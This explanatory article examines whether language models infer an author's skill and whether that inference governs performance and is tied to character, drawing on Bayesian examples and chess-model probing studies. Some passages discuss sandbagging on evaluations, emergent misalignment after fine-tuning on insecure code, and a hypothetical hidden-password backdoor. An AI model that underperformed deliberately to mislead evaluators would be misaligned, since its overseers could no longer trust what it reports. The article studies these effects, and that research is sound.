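# Author competence in language models: how inferred skill affects performance, and whether it is tied to character

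## What it means for a language model to infer how skilled an author is

Author competence is a language model's working estimate of how skilled the writer of a text is, meaning how likely the writer is to get things right. A language model continues text, and the quality of its continuation can depend on the quality of what came before. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write computer code, wrote worse code for the same task after three examples with subtle bugs than after three correct ones. The bugs made the programmer seem less skilled, and one explanation for the worse code is that Codex continued the file as such a programmer would have.

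### Predicting a text and its author

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model on a very large body of documents until it is good at predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. The resulting base model only continues the text it is given, though a developer can get rudimentary answers from it by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, using demonstrations, ratings or task rewards, so that the assistant's replies become reliably useful.

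Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked multiplication, which a model needs some version of the multiplication procedure to continue correctly. To continue a forum thread, it must likewise represent, to some extent, the people in the thread, including their aims and writing habits. A persona is a character, real or invented, that a language model simulates in this way. According to the persona selection model, the assistant that users talk to is also a persona, which post-training selects and refines.

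To predict text accurately, a language model has to fit its predictions to the writer's skill, among other traits. Suppose a student in the second week of an economics course writes an essay that confuses a fall in demand with a movement along the demand curve. A model that predicts a flawless treatment of elasticity in the next paragraph will give low probability to the words that actually follow, and training penalises it for that. Training also penalises the opposite mistake. A specialist's published proof rarely drops a minus sign, so a model that keeps predicting such slips gives too little probability to the correct steps.

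Few documents carry a label that gives that level. Skill is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains several things people do observe. Someone in a windowless office who sees a colleague come in with a wet umbrella infers rain, and then expects the next colleague to be wet as well. Rain is the latent variable here and the umbrellas are the evidence. For text, the corresponding calculation adds up the predictions for each kind of author, weighted by how probable that kind of author is given the text so far:

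P(next step | text) = Σ P(author type | text) × P(next step | author type, text)

Suppose half the people who post algebra on a forum are strong and get 95 per cent of their steps right, and the other half are weak and get 60 per cent right. Before reading anything, an ideal predictor gives the next step about a 78 per cent chance of being right. After three correct steps, the author has an 80 per cent chance of being strong, and the next step has an 88 per cent chance of being right. After three wrong steps, the author is almost certainly weak, and the chance that the next step is right falls to 60 per cent. The predictor's own ability at algebra does not change. A program that generates text by sampling from these probabilities will make mistakes at the predicted rate. If it always picks the most likely step instead, it will write the correct one even after three errors, because that step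 still has a 60 per cent chance, and the low estimate of skill will not affect the output.

The formula describes ideal prediction, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network contains anything that acts as "author type". If it does, we can call it the author variable, meaning a hidden summary, inferred from the text so far, of what kind of author is writing. This summary includes both author competence, which is the author's skill, and character, which is the author's intentions and values, such as honesty, care or malice.

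### Ability and performance

The algebra example shows the difference between latent capability and displayed performance, which a test score does not distinguish. Latent capability is what a model can do under the best prompting or after light fine-tuning (a small amount of further training), while displayed performance is what it does under a given prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives a similar definition of capability. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than pre-training used, or altering its internals, provided the technique draws on an existing ability rather than adding a new one. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires that ability.

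The proviso is hard to apply because a few hundred training examples may bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. The definition also gives only sufficient conditions, so failing to find a good prompt does not prove that the ability is missing, and measured capability is in practice a lower bound.

A language model can perform worse than it is able to for many ordinary reasons, such as an ambiguous question or an odd format. The kind of interest here is persona-conditioned underperformance, in which a model does worse because the author it is simulating seems unskilled, without trying to mislead whoever is running the test.

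### Who writes and who asks

A base model continuing an essay has only one person's skill to estimate, the essayist's, while a chat model has both the user's and the answerer's. An author cue is evidence about who is writing the output, and a user cue is evidence about who is asking for it. The same words can be either, depending on where they appear. For example, "I've studied this topic in depth for years" is a user cue in the user's message and an author cue in the reply.

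Models respond to cues about a user's expertise. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) recorded a model's internal activations on sentences in which a user sounds like an expert and on sentences in which a user sounds like a beginner. They then subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other, which gave a direction in the model's activation space that represents the user's expertise. When they added this direction to the activations of two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the reading level of the answers to professional questions rose, and when they subtracted it, the level fell. This shows a change in how the answers were pitched, but reading level doesn't measure whether they were correct.

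User cues can affect correctness as well. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the asker in front of multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model of early 2024, answered 95.6 per cent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 91.7 per cent for an American with little education, and 69.3 per cent for an Iranian with little education. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same comparison. Part of Claude's drop probably comes from refusals, which do not count as correct answers: across the experiments it declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 per cent of the time, against 3.6 per cent with no biography. (Poole-Dayan and colleagues follow earlier work in using "sandbagging" for worse answers to users who seem less educated. The word has since come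 to mean deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, and that is its sense from here on.)

A model's estimate of the user can also affect its answers by changing how much it defers to them. The online post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes an experiment in which Llama-2-13b-chat solved a school arithmetic problem and the user then insisted on a wrong answer. Llama accepted the wrong answer 62 per cent of the time. That rose to 97 per cent when the experimenter shifted its internal estimate of the user towards "educated", and fell to 39 per cent when the shift went the other way. When Llama was wrong and the user was right, the "educated" shift again made it yield more often. The shift therefore changed how much Llama deferred to the user, but the experiment doesn't measure how good an arithmetician Llama was simulating. One old model on one kind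 of problem is weak evidence about chat models in general, but it is enough to show that prompts such as "I am a beginner" and "you are a beginner" need separate tests.

The model may still process the two kinds of cue in partly the same way. Fuentes and Mueller tested their user-expertise direction on a hiring task, in which the model takes a résumé and outputs a hiring decision. Subtracting the direction cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95 to 41 per cent, and Gemma-2-9B's from 78 to 53. The candidate is neither the user nor the author of the reply, which suggests that the direction relates to competence more broadly. This result doesn't show that the direction also sets the competence of the model's own answers.

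### Three claims

The proposal that inferred skill matters contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The estimation claim is that a language model estimates the author's competence from the text so far. The control claim is that this estimate governs how well the model then performs. The coupling claim is that competence is tied to character, so a change in one tends to change the other, even when nobody has acted on the second.

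The control claim requires some version of the estimation claim, because an estimate must exist before it can affect the output. But the estimation claim can be true without the control claim. A model might infer that an amateur wrote a proof and still supply the best possible next line, and post-training might well teach it to do so. A model might also write buggy code after buggy examples by copying a local pattern, without estimating anyone's skill. The coupling claim could be false even if the other two are true. Fiction has many characters who are kind but incompetent, and many who are skilled but dishonest, so a model trained on it could learn that skill and goodness vary separately.

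Recent models can extract a surprising amount of information about authors from very little text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. But the models were recognising individuals, which relies on familiarity. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by authors unknown to it. An estimate of competence would have to work for unfamiliar authors too. The models were also asked directly about authorship, so the study doesn't show whether they use such information when the task is to write the next line of code.

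If competence and character are coupled in a language model, a prompt or a round of training that makes the model act less able may also make it less honest. Evaluators would then find it harder to tell sandbagging, where a model underperforms deliberately, from an innocent drop in performance. Developers who train only for ability would also be shaping the model's values.

### Where the idea comes from

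Two works from 2022 set out the view behind these claims. The earlier is *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT was instead a simulator, and that goals, knowledge and limits belonged to the characters it produced, which janus called simulacra. On this view, a failed test primarily reflects the character who took it. A better simulator would not necessarily produce characters who do better on tests, because predicting a poor student accurately means predicting the student's errors.

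In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) put the idea in a form that experiments could test. He claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then causally affect what the models write. The first claim corresponds to estimation and the second to control, though both concern beliefs and goals rather than skill.

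One of his examples, though, is close to being about skill. A version of GPT-3 was given a prompt about a person named Pat watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then added that this is wrong and explained why. The model could produce the correct physics in both cases, but it attributed that knowledge to the physicist and the narrator, not to the novice.

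Andreas ran a controlled test with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 unlabelled ten-sentence articles, each by a single author. A linear classifier recovered the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A text 89 per cent of the time. So a network trained only to predict text can learn to represent an author's type, and that representation can steer what it writes. However, these authors differed in their beliefs, not in their reasoning ability. Andreas also warned that the results he gathered from larger models covered only narrow aspects of belief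 and intention.

Andreas's most direct evidence about performance comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which popular misconceptions are common. A model answered truthfully about 38 per cent of the time with a standard prompt, 58 per cent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and under 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Andreas treats this as evidence about desires, since the helpful prompt described an author who wanted to tell the truth. But a professor who deliberates is also likely to know the answer, and a believer in pseudoscience may be sincere. Because the prompts changed apparent honesty and apparent skill together, we cannot tell from the scores which of the two affected the model's truthfulness.

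## Why predicting text would tie an author's skill to the author's intentions

A mistake leaves the same doubt about its author's skill and honesty as the Professor Smith prompt does. Someone who sees only a function with a security hole can't be sure whether the programmer didn't know any better or put it there on purpose. Anything that predicts what the programmer will write next has to allow for both possibilities. This is the theoretical reason to expect a language model's estimate of an author's skill to affect its estimate of the author's intentions.

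### The mixture formula

The formula in the previous section added up predictions over types of author. To bring in intentions, let each type have two parts, a level of skill (s) and an intent (i):

P(next text | context) = Σ P(next text | s, i, context) × P(s, i | context)

The sum runs over every combination of skill and intent, and "context" is everything the model has read so far. P(next text | s, i, context) is the probability that an author with skill s and intent i would continue the text this way, so it contains the model's knowledge of how experts, beginners and saboteurs write. P(s, i | context) is the weight the model gives to that type of author, and these weights together make up the author variable.

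Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(s, i | context) ∝ P(s, i) × P(context | s, i)

Here P(s, i) is the prior, meaning how common this type of author is before considering any evidence, and P(context | s, i) is the probability that such an author would have written the context. The sign ∝ means the products still need rescaling to add up to one.

The general argument for such a formula comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, in which Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) ask why a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They argue that real documents stay coherent over long stretches, so a model in training has to infer a hidden concept that runs through the document to predict the next words. The model then treats a prompt full of examples as another such document, with the task as the hidden concept. *PICLe* (2024) replaces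 concepts with personas and writes the probability of an answer as a sum over personas, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. Skill would be one part of such a persona.

Trained models do sometimes behave as the formula predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question they showed it up to 128 earlier answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also pushed the model towards the persona or away from it with activation steering (adding a direction to its activations, as Fuentes and Mueller did). They fitted this equation to the results:

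log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. b sets the starting odds, γ sets the weight of the examples, a sets the weight of the steering, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers had not used to fit it.

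This is good evidence that something like Bayesian updating can describe how a prompt changes a model's apparent character. It is weaker evidence about authors, because Bigelow and colleagues got similar results on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial sentences. The hidden variable could therefore just as easily be a rule about labels as a kind of person. The persona questions also tested only what the model would say about itself, not whether it could do anything well.

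### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model is continuing a code file whose author belongs to one of four types.

| Author | Prior | Chance that a function has a flaw | Probability after one flaw | Probability after three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, benign | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.147 | 0.002 |
| Incompetent, benign | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.588 | 0.542 |
| Competent, malicious | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
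| Incompetent, malicious | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.244 |

Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance of a flaw gives 0.030, 0.120, 0.030 and 0.024. These products add up to 0.204, the chance that the first function has a flaw. Dividing each product by 0.204 gives the probabilities after one flaw. For three flaws, each prior is multiplied by the corresponding chance three times before dividing by the new total.

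One flaw raises the probability that the author is incompetent from 0.34 to 0.71, the probability that the author is malicious from 0.10 to 0.26, and the expected flaw rate for the next function from 20 to 39 per cent. After three flaws, these figures are 0.79, 0.46 and 47 per cent. The second and third flaws raise the estimate of incompetence only slightly but nearly double the estimate of malice, because the first flaw already makes a competent and benign author unlikely. Further flaws mostly help distinguish authors who get 40 per cent of functions wrong from those who get more wrong, and in this example the authors with the highest rates are the malicious ones.

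Good code has the opposite effect. After three flawless functions, the probability of incompetence is 0.11, the probability of malice is 0.02, and the expected flaw rate is 10 per cent.

Even after three flaws, the most probable type is still the well-meaning programmer who isn't very skilled. A model that followed the formula would therefore behave maliciously more often than before, but not most of the time. If a real model discounts repeated evidence in the way Bigelow and colleagues found, it would probably change less between the first flaw and the third than in the table.

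### Skill and malice as rival explanations

In the example, a flaw makes both incompetence and malice more likely. But either is enough to explain the flaw, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. An employee who misses a meeting may be ill or may have forgotten it. A doctor's note makes forgetting less likely, even if illness and forgetfulness are unrelated.

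If, after one flaw, the model also learns that the author is competent, only two types remain, each with a product of 0.030, so the probability of malice is 50 per cent. If it learns instead that the author is incompetent, the products are 0.120 and 0.024, and the probability of malice is 17 per cent. Likewise, learning that the author is malicious lowers the probability of incompetence from 71 to 44 per cent, because malice already accounts for the flaw.

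Before any code appears, the same information about skill has a small effect in the opposite direction. The probability of malice is 9 per cent for a competent author and 12 per cent for an incompetent one. Evidence of skill can therefore raise or lower the probability of malice, depending on whether the context includes a flaw.

The kind of flaw matters too. Suppose incompetent authors make a certain beginner's slip 40 per cent of the time whatever their intentions, while competent benign authors make it 2 per cent of the time and competent malicious authors 3 per cent. With the same priors, one such slip raises the probability of incompetence to 0.91 and leaves the probability of malice at 0.12. Now suppose the flaw is a hidden password that would let the author into the system later, and that the four types, in the order of the table, write one in 0.1, 1, 30 and 20 per cent of functions.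 One such password raises the probability of malice to 0.88, but raises the probability of incompetence only from 0.34 to 0.37. Predicting an author's character from flawed code therefore requires knowing which types of author write that kind of flaw.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a similar separation in fine-tuned models. They trained two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on either incorrect advice or advice in the voice of an evil character, covering subjects such as health and car maintenance. Training on incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but produced almost no malicious answers. Training on the evil character produced many more malicious answers and left the MMLU scores nearly unchanged.

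This is roughly consistent with incorrect advice being mainly evidence of ignorance and evil advice being mainly evidence of intent. But training on wrong answers may lower scores simply by teaching a model to give wrong answers. The evil answers were also openly malicious, so the models had little to infer from mistakes. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Other experiments have found broader harm after training on incorrect advice.

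### Two sources of coupling

A model can learn to link skill with character because the two are correlated in its training text. If scam emails tend to be badly written, the model will learn to associate bad writing with dishonesty. If villains in novels tend to be brilliant, it will learn the opposite association for fiction. A cue about skill will then change the model's estimate of character even when the context contains no mistakes. The priors in the worked example include a weak association of this kind, which is why the probability of malice started at 9 per cent for competent authors and 12 per cent for incompetent ones.

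Skill and intent can also become linked without any association in the training text, because incompetence and malice are rival explanations for the same flaw. If the priors instead make exactly 10 per cent of both competent and incompetent authors malicious, an author's skill is not evidence about malice until the model sees a flaw. After one flaw, the probability of malice is 53 per cent for a competent author and 14 per cent for an incompetent one.

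A developer who wants to weaken the coupling could add documents about kind people who are bad at their jobs. This would change how often the traits occur together, but ignorance and ill will would still be rival explanations for a security hole, because either can produce one.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, extends the idea of inferring an author from the prompt to training. In their account, pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the assistant character, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then supplies evidence. When developers train the model to give a certain response to a certain input, hypotheses under which the assistant would respond that way gain weight, and the others lose weight. The result is still a distribution, so the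 conversation can shift the assistant further. On this view, one predicts what an AI system will do by asking what the assistant character would do.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the assistant is one consistent persona or that the simulation is always accurate. They allow that post-training can teach abilities that no persona in the pre-training text has, such as using the syntax for calling software tools. They also discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictor on new evidence, and judge it somewhat too strong for what experiments have shown. They leave open how much of a system's behaviour the persona explains.

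Marks and colleagues' main example of inference from training involves both skill and character. When developers fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities into code, it can start saying harmful things in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues write that inserting vulnerabilities is evidence against being a "competent, ethical assistant" and in favour of someone who is malicious, subversive or generally sarcastic. The quoted phrase combines competence and ethics, but the alternatives they list all concern character. They leave out the well-meaning but incompetent programmer, the explanation that gained the most from one flaw in the worked example.

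There may be a good reason for leaving that programmer out. A vulnerability that nobody asked for, in a short and otherwise tidy piece of code, may be closer to the hidden password than to the beginner's slip. But that depends on who writes such code in the training text, and much of the world's insecure code comes from people who were in a hurry or never learned to write code securely. Marks and colleagues base their explanation on co-occurrence: a person who would write insecure code on purpose is more likely than others to want to hurt people. The worked example suggests that the model's estimate of skill should also change, by an amount that depends on how deliberate the flaws look.

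Explaining away also fits their observation that the fine-tuned model does not become broadly harmful if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The request is enough to account for the vulnerability, so there is less reason to infer either malice or ignorance.

### Four predictions

If the estimation, control and coupling claims are all true, experiments should find the following:

1. Flaws of one kind in the context raise the rate of flaws of unrelated kinds.
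2. The better performance stays recoverable.
3. The model has a compact internal representation of skill, and altering it changes performance.
4. Cues about skill change the character that the model displays, and cues about character change its skill.

One flaw in a text should make other kinds of flaw more likely, because skill is fairly general. A programmer whose loops stop one step too early is also more likely than average to forget to check the user's input. Under the mixture formula, a flaw raises the probability of every continuation that unskilled authors favour, including ones that look nothing like the flaw. How far the effect spreads should depend on how general skill is among the authors of the training text. Plenty of bad spellers are good at mathematics, so a failure to spread from spelling to algebra would be only weak evidence against the theory, weaker than a failure to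 spread from one kind of bug to another.

Performance should be recoverable because the context changes the probabilities the model assigns to continuations but leaves its knowledge of better ones in place. Marks and colleagues say that base models can write high-quality code but often write something worse, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. When a prompt causes the low performance, recovery is easy to show but proves little, because the prompt never changed the network. A harder test keeps the flaws in the context and adds evidence that the author is skilled. Recovery after fine-tuning is a harder test still, because fine-tuning changes the network and may damage the ability itself. A quick recovery then suggests that the ability survived, whereas long retraining could have taught it again.

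"Compact" means that one or a few directions in the model's activations should carry most of the estimate of skill. The steering results of Bigelow and colleagues give this some support. In their fitted equation, steering shifts the log odds of a persona by the same amount however many examples are in the prompt, as a change in the prior would. But steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

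Even successful steering is weaker evidence than it seems, because different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's output is insensitive to many directions in its activations, so adding one of those directions to a steering vector does not change its effect. They tested this with five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two small models. Adding random perpendicular vectors changed the measured trait by only about an eighth of a standard deviation on average. In one case, two vectors they extracted by different methods had similar effects on sentiment even though the angle between them was more than 90 degrees.

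A vector that makes a model perform worse would therefore not prove that the model uses that exact direction to represent skill. The evidence would be stronger if activity along the direction also changed without intervention when the context contained signs that the author is skilled or unskilled, and if blocking that change removed the effect of those signs on performance.

The theory allows skill and character to be coupled in either direction, so an experimenter could count almost any change in character as a success. Explaining away makes the prediction more definite when the prompt contains flawed code. Adding that an expert wrote the code should make the model display worse character than it does with the code alone, while adding that a beginner wrote it should make the model display better character. Adding that a saboteur wrote it should make the model's later mistakes look less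 like a beginner's. If the prompt contains no flaw, the direction depends on which traits go together in the training text, so the experimenter would have to measure that first.

### Copying without an author

A rival explanation for the effect of flawed text is that the model copies the flaws without estimating who wrote them. A file tends to use the same variable names, layout and habits throughout, so a model in training can lower its prediction errors by guessing that the next loop will look like the last one. If the last loop had a bug, the copy will have it too. Copying alone would explain why Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, as long as the new bugs resembled the old ones.

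The copying account and the author account both predict that a bug will tend to recur, that more examples of it will make it recur more often, and that performance will recover when someone deletes the examples. Observing these results therefore wouldn't show which account is right.

Copying from the context and inferring the author's skill lead to different predictions about flaws that the context doesn't contain. If the only bugs in a file are loops that stop too early, a lower estimate of the author's skill gives a reason to expect that the next function will leave out a security check, but copying doesn't. The predictions also differ for cues that contain nothing to copy. The sentence "a first-year student wrote this file" has no bugs in it, so if it leads to more bugs, the model must be using some association between students and bugs. Copying also gives no reason to expect an internal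 representation of skill that affects unrelated tasks, or to expect buggy code to make a model less honest.

In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model could not have matched the persona by repeating one word. It had to connect the answer to what the statement meant. It could still have done this through a more sophisticated kind of copying, by finding the most similar earlier statement and reusing its answer.

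As the pattern a model copies becomes more abstract, copying becomes hard to tell apart from inferring an author. A model can copy "loops that stop too early" without inferring anything about who wrote them. A model that copies "careless code" will produce new kinds of bugs, and one that copies "careless work" will also get facts wrong, which is the same effect an estimate of the author's competence would have. So how much the new flaws differ from the original ones matters more than whether flaws carry over at all. A model may also do both. The original bugs should then recur most often, with a smaller increase in unrelated flaws, and that smaller increase is the part that bears on author competence.

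Unrelated flaws could also increase because a prompt full of bugs is unusual text, and a model may do worse on anything after an unusual prompt. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a comparison prompt that is just as unusual but clearly skilful, such as correct code in a very strange style. If performance falls after the buggy prompt but not after the strange one, unfamiliarity is not the cause.

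## Internal representations of skill: chess models and reliable speakers

Chess is a convenient place to look for an estimate of skill inside a network because it has measures of skill that essays and code files lack. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent of the available points. Chess engines, which play far better than any human, can also judge single moves.

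Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games from Lichess, a chess website. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other 16 layers and 50 million. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules, board or ratings. After training, 99.8 per cent of the larger model's moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reproducing memorised games.

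### Finding skill with a linear probe

Each layer of these networks outputs 512 numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and bases its answer on the total. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. The probe can do very little by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already computed the property and stored it in a simple form. An untrained network also passes on some information about its input, so researchers run the same probe on one for comparison.

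Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a guess near the middle of that range would usually be close. Karvonen then set an easier but more informative task, distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 per cent on an untrained network of the same size. For the smaller model, the figures were 88.6 and 70.2 per cent.

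This is good evidence for the estimation claim, at least for players at the two ends of the scale. The models learned to represent the difference between strong and weak players even though the training data didn't label them. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and the network might never use it to choose a move.

### Changing the estimate

To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen computed a skill vector, which was the model's average activation over 2,000 high-skill games minus its average over 2,000 low-skill games, again between turns 25 and 35. Karvonen added the vector to the activations in several layers, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish, a leading engine, at its weakest setting (a rating of about 1300). Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win percentages,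 counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and start | Unaltered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard board | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard board | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the vector made both models play much worse. This is the less impressive half of the result, because many kinds of interference would do the same. But Karvonen found that over 98 per cent of moves stayed legal, so the models hadn't simply broken down.

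It is much harder to improve a network's play by accident. On the standard board, though, the larger model gained less than 3 points, and Karvonen reported the best of several settings. Karvonen suggests this is because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, higher than the models could manage. If a model's estimate of skill is already above its own ability, raising the estimate won't help much.

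### Why random moves make the model play badly

After 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like those of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

The other possibility is that the positions were unfamiliar. People rarely reach them, and a network may be worse at finding good moves in them. The probe result doesn't rule this out. Karvonen had fitted the probe on ordinary games, and it had only two possible outputs, so it could have classified a strange game as "low" for reasons unrelated to skill.

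Adding the vector brought the larger model back to 43.2 per cent, recovering half of what it had lost, and the smaller model recovered slightly less than half. The vector is the same in every game, so it can't contain information about where the pieces are or which move is best. The network must already have been able to play these positions better than it did, so at least half of the larger model's drop was underperformance rather than inability. The other half could be due to unfamiliarity, or to the vector correcting the estimate of skill imperfectly.

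A useful further test would start from openings that are just as rare but sound, such as those an engine would produce by avoiding popular moves without weakening its position. If the model played well after these, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for the drop in performance.

Simple copying is a poor explanation, because a random move from the opening is usually impossible or pointless to repeat ten turns later. A model that continues the pattern has to represent something more general, such as aimless play. The vector may represent the skill level of the game as a whole rather than that of the player about to move, since chess sites tend to pair players of similar strength and both sides moved at random in the random openings.

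### Models that receive a rating

Some chess models are given the players' ratings as an input. We can't use them to learn whether a network would estimate skill unprompted, but we can change the rating while keeping the position the same, which removes the problem of unfamiliarity.

Allie, a model of 355 million parameters, is one of these. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million Lichess games, each with both players' ratings in front. They encoded a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000:

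e(k) = γ·e(weak) + (1 − γ)·e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A rating of 1500, for example, is 60 per cent "weak" and 40 per cent "strong". Allie played people on Lichess with its rating input set to match each opponent. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Even a version with the input fixed at 2500 that always played its most probable move reached only 2260 against the stronger group. Allie matched these players, at 2528, only when it could search ahead through possible continuations. A high rating in the input draws on the ability the network already has, but doesn't enable it to calculate like a grandmaster.

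Allie's first-choice move was also legal 99.9 per cent of the time in randomly generated games, though this fell to 96.6 per cent when the king was in check. This rules out the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which a network can't follow the rules in random positions. Legal moves can still be very bad, though, so unfamiliarity could still make a network play worse.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Maia-2, another model that takes ratings as input, when it plays like a weaker player. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given low ratings and finds the best move when given high ones. They then fitted probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating,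 so the model still represented threats even when its moves failed to address them.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on positions held out from training. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating and then used it at lower ones, which suggests that the retraining did not just teach the layer the answers. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept, without retraining, also raised the share to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features.

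This strongly supports the prediction that better performance stays recoverable. It doesn't show how much of a model's weak play in general hides ability, because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 was known to solve at a high rating.

The rating can also change how the network computes its move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer model in which the rating is again a position on a straight line between a weak vector and a strong one. The study removed the attention heads (components that move information between squares) one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's score for a move. When the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) were on average 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer deeper in the network. The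 heads that mattered for blunders also shifted deeper, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose, so the shift wasn't just growing confidence in good moves. Maia-3's designers chose the straight line, so the model isn't evidence that networks arrange skill this way by themselves.

### Playing better than the authors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to imitate chess players can sometimes play better than the best of them. They trained 50-million-parameter models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, without giving the models any ratings. They then varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a move other than its most probable one. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

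The explanation is a kind of majority vote. As in the algebra example, a model that always takes the most probable option avoids errors it would make by sampling, and this can work even when most players go wrong. If 40 per cent of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among four mistakes, the best move is still the most probable, because each mistake has only 15 per cent. This works only if players make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them, and the researchers suggest this was because its training games were less varied.

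So a model can play better than every author in its data without simulating a better author. This matters for the control claim because a rise in performance may come from how a program picks from the model's probabilities rather than from a higher estimate of skill. The same effect might explain part of Karvonen's gain. If strong players' moves vary less, adding a skill vector might concentrate the model's probability on fewer moves, much as a low temperature does. Testing the vector at a temperature near zero would show how much of the gain remains.

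### Reliable and unreliable speakers

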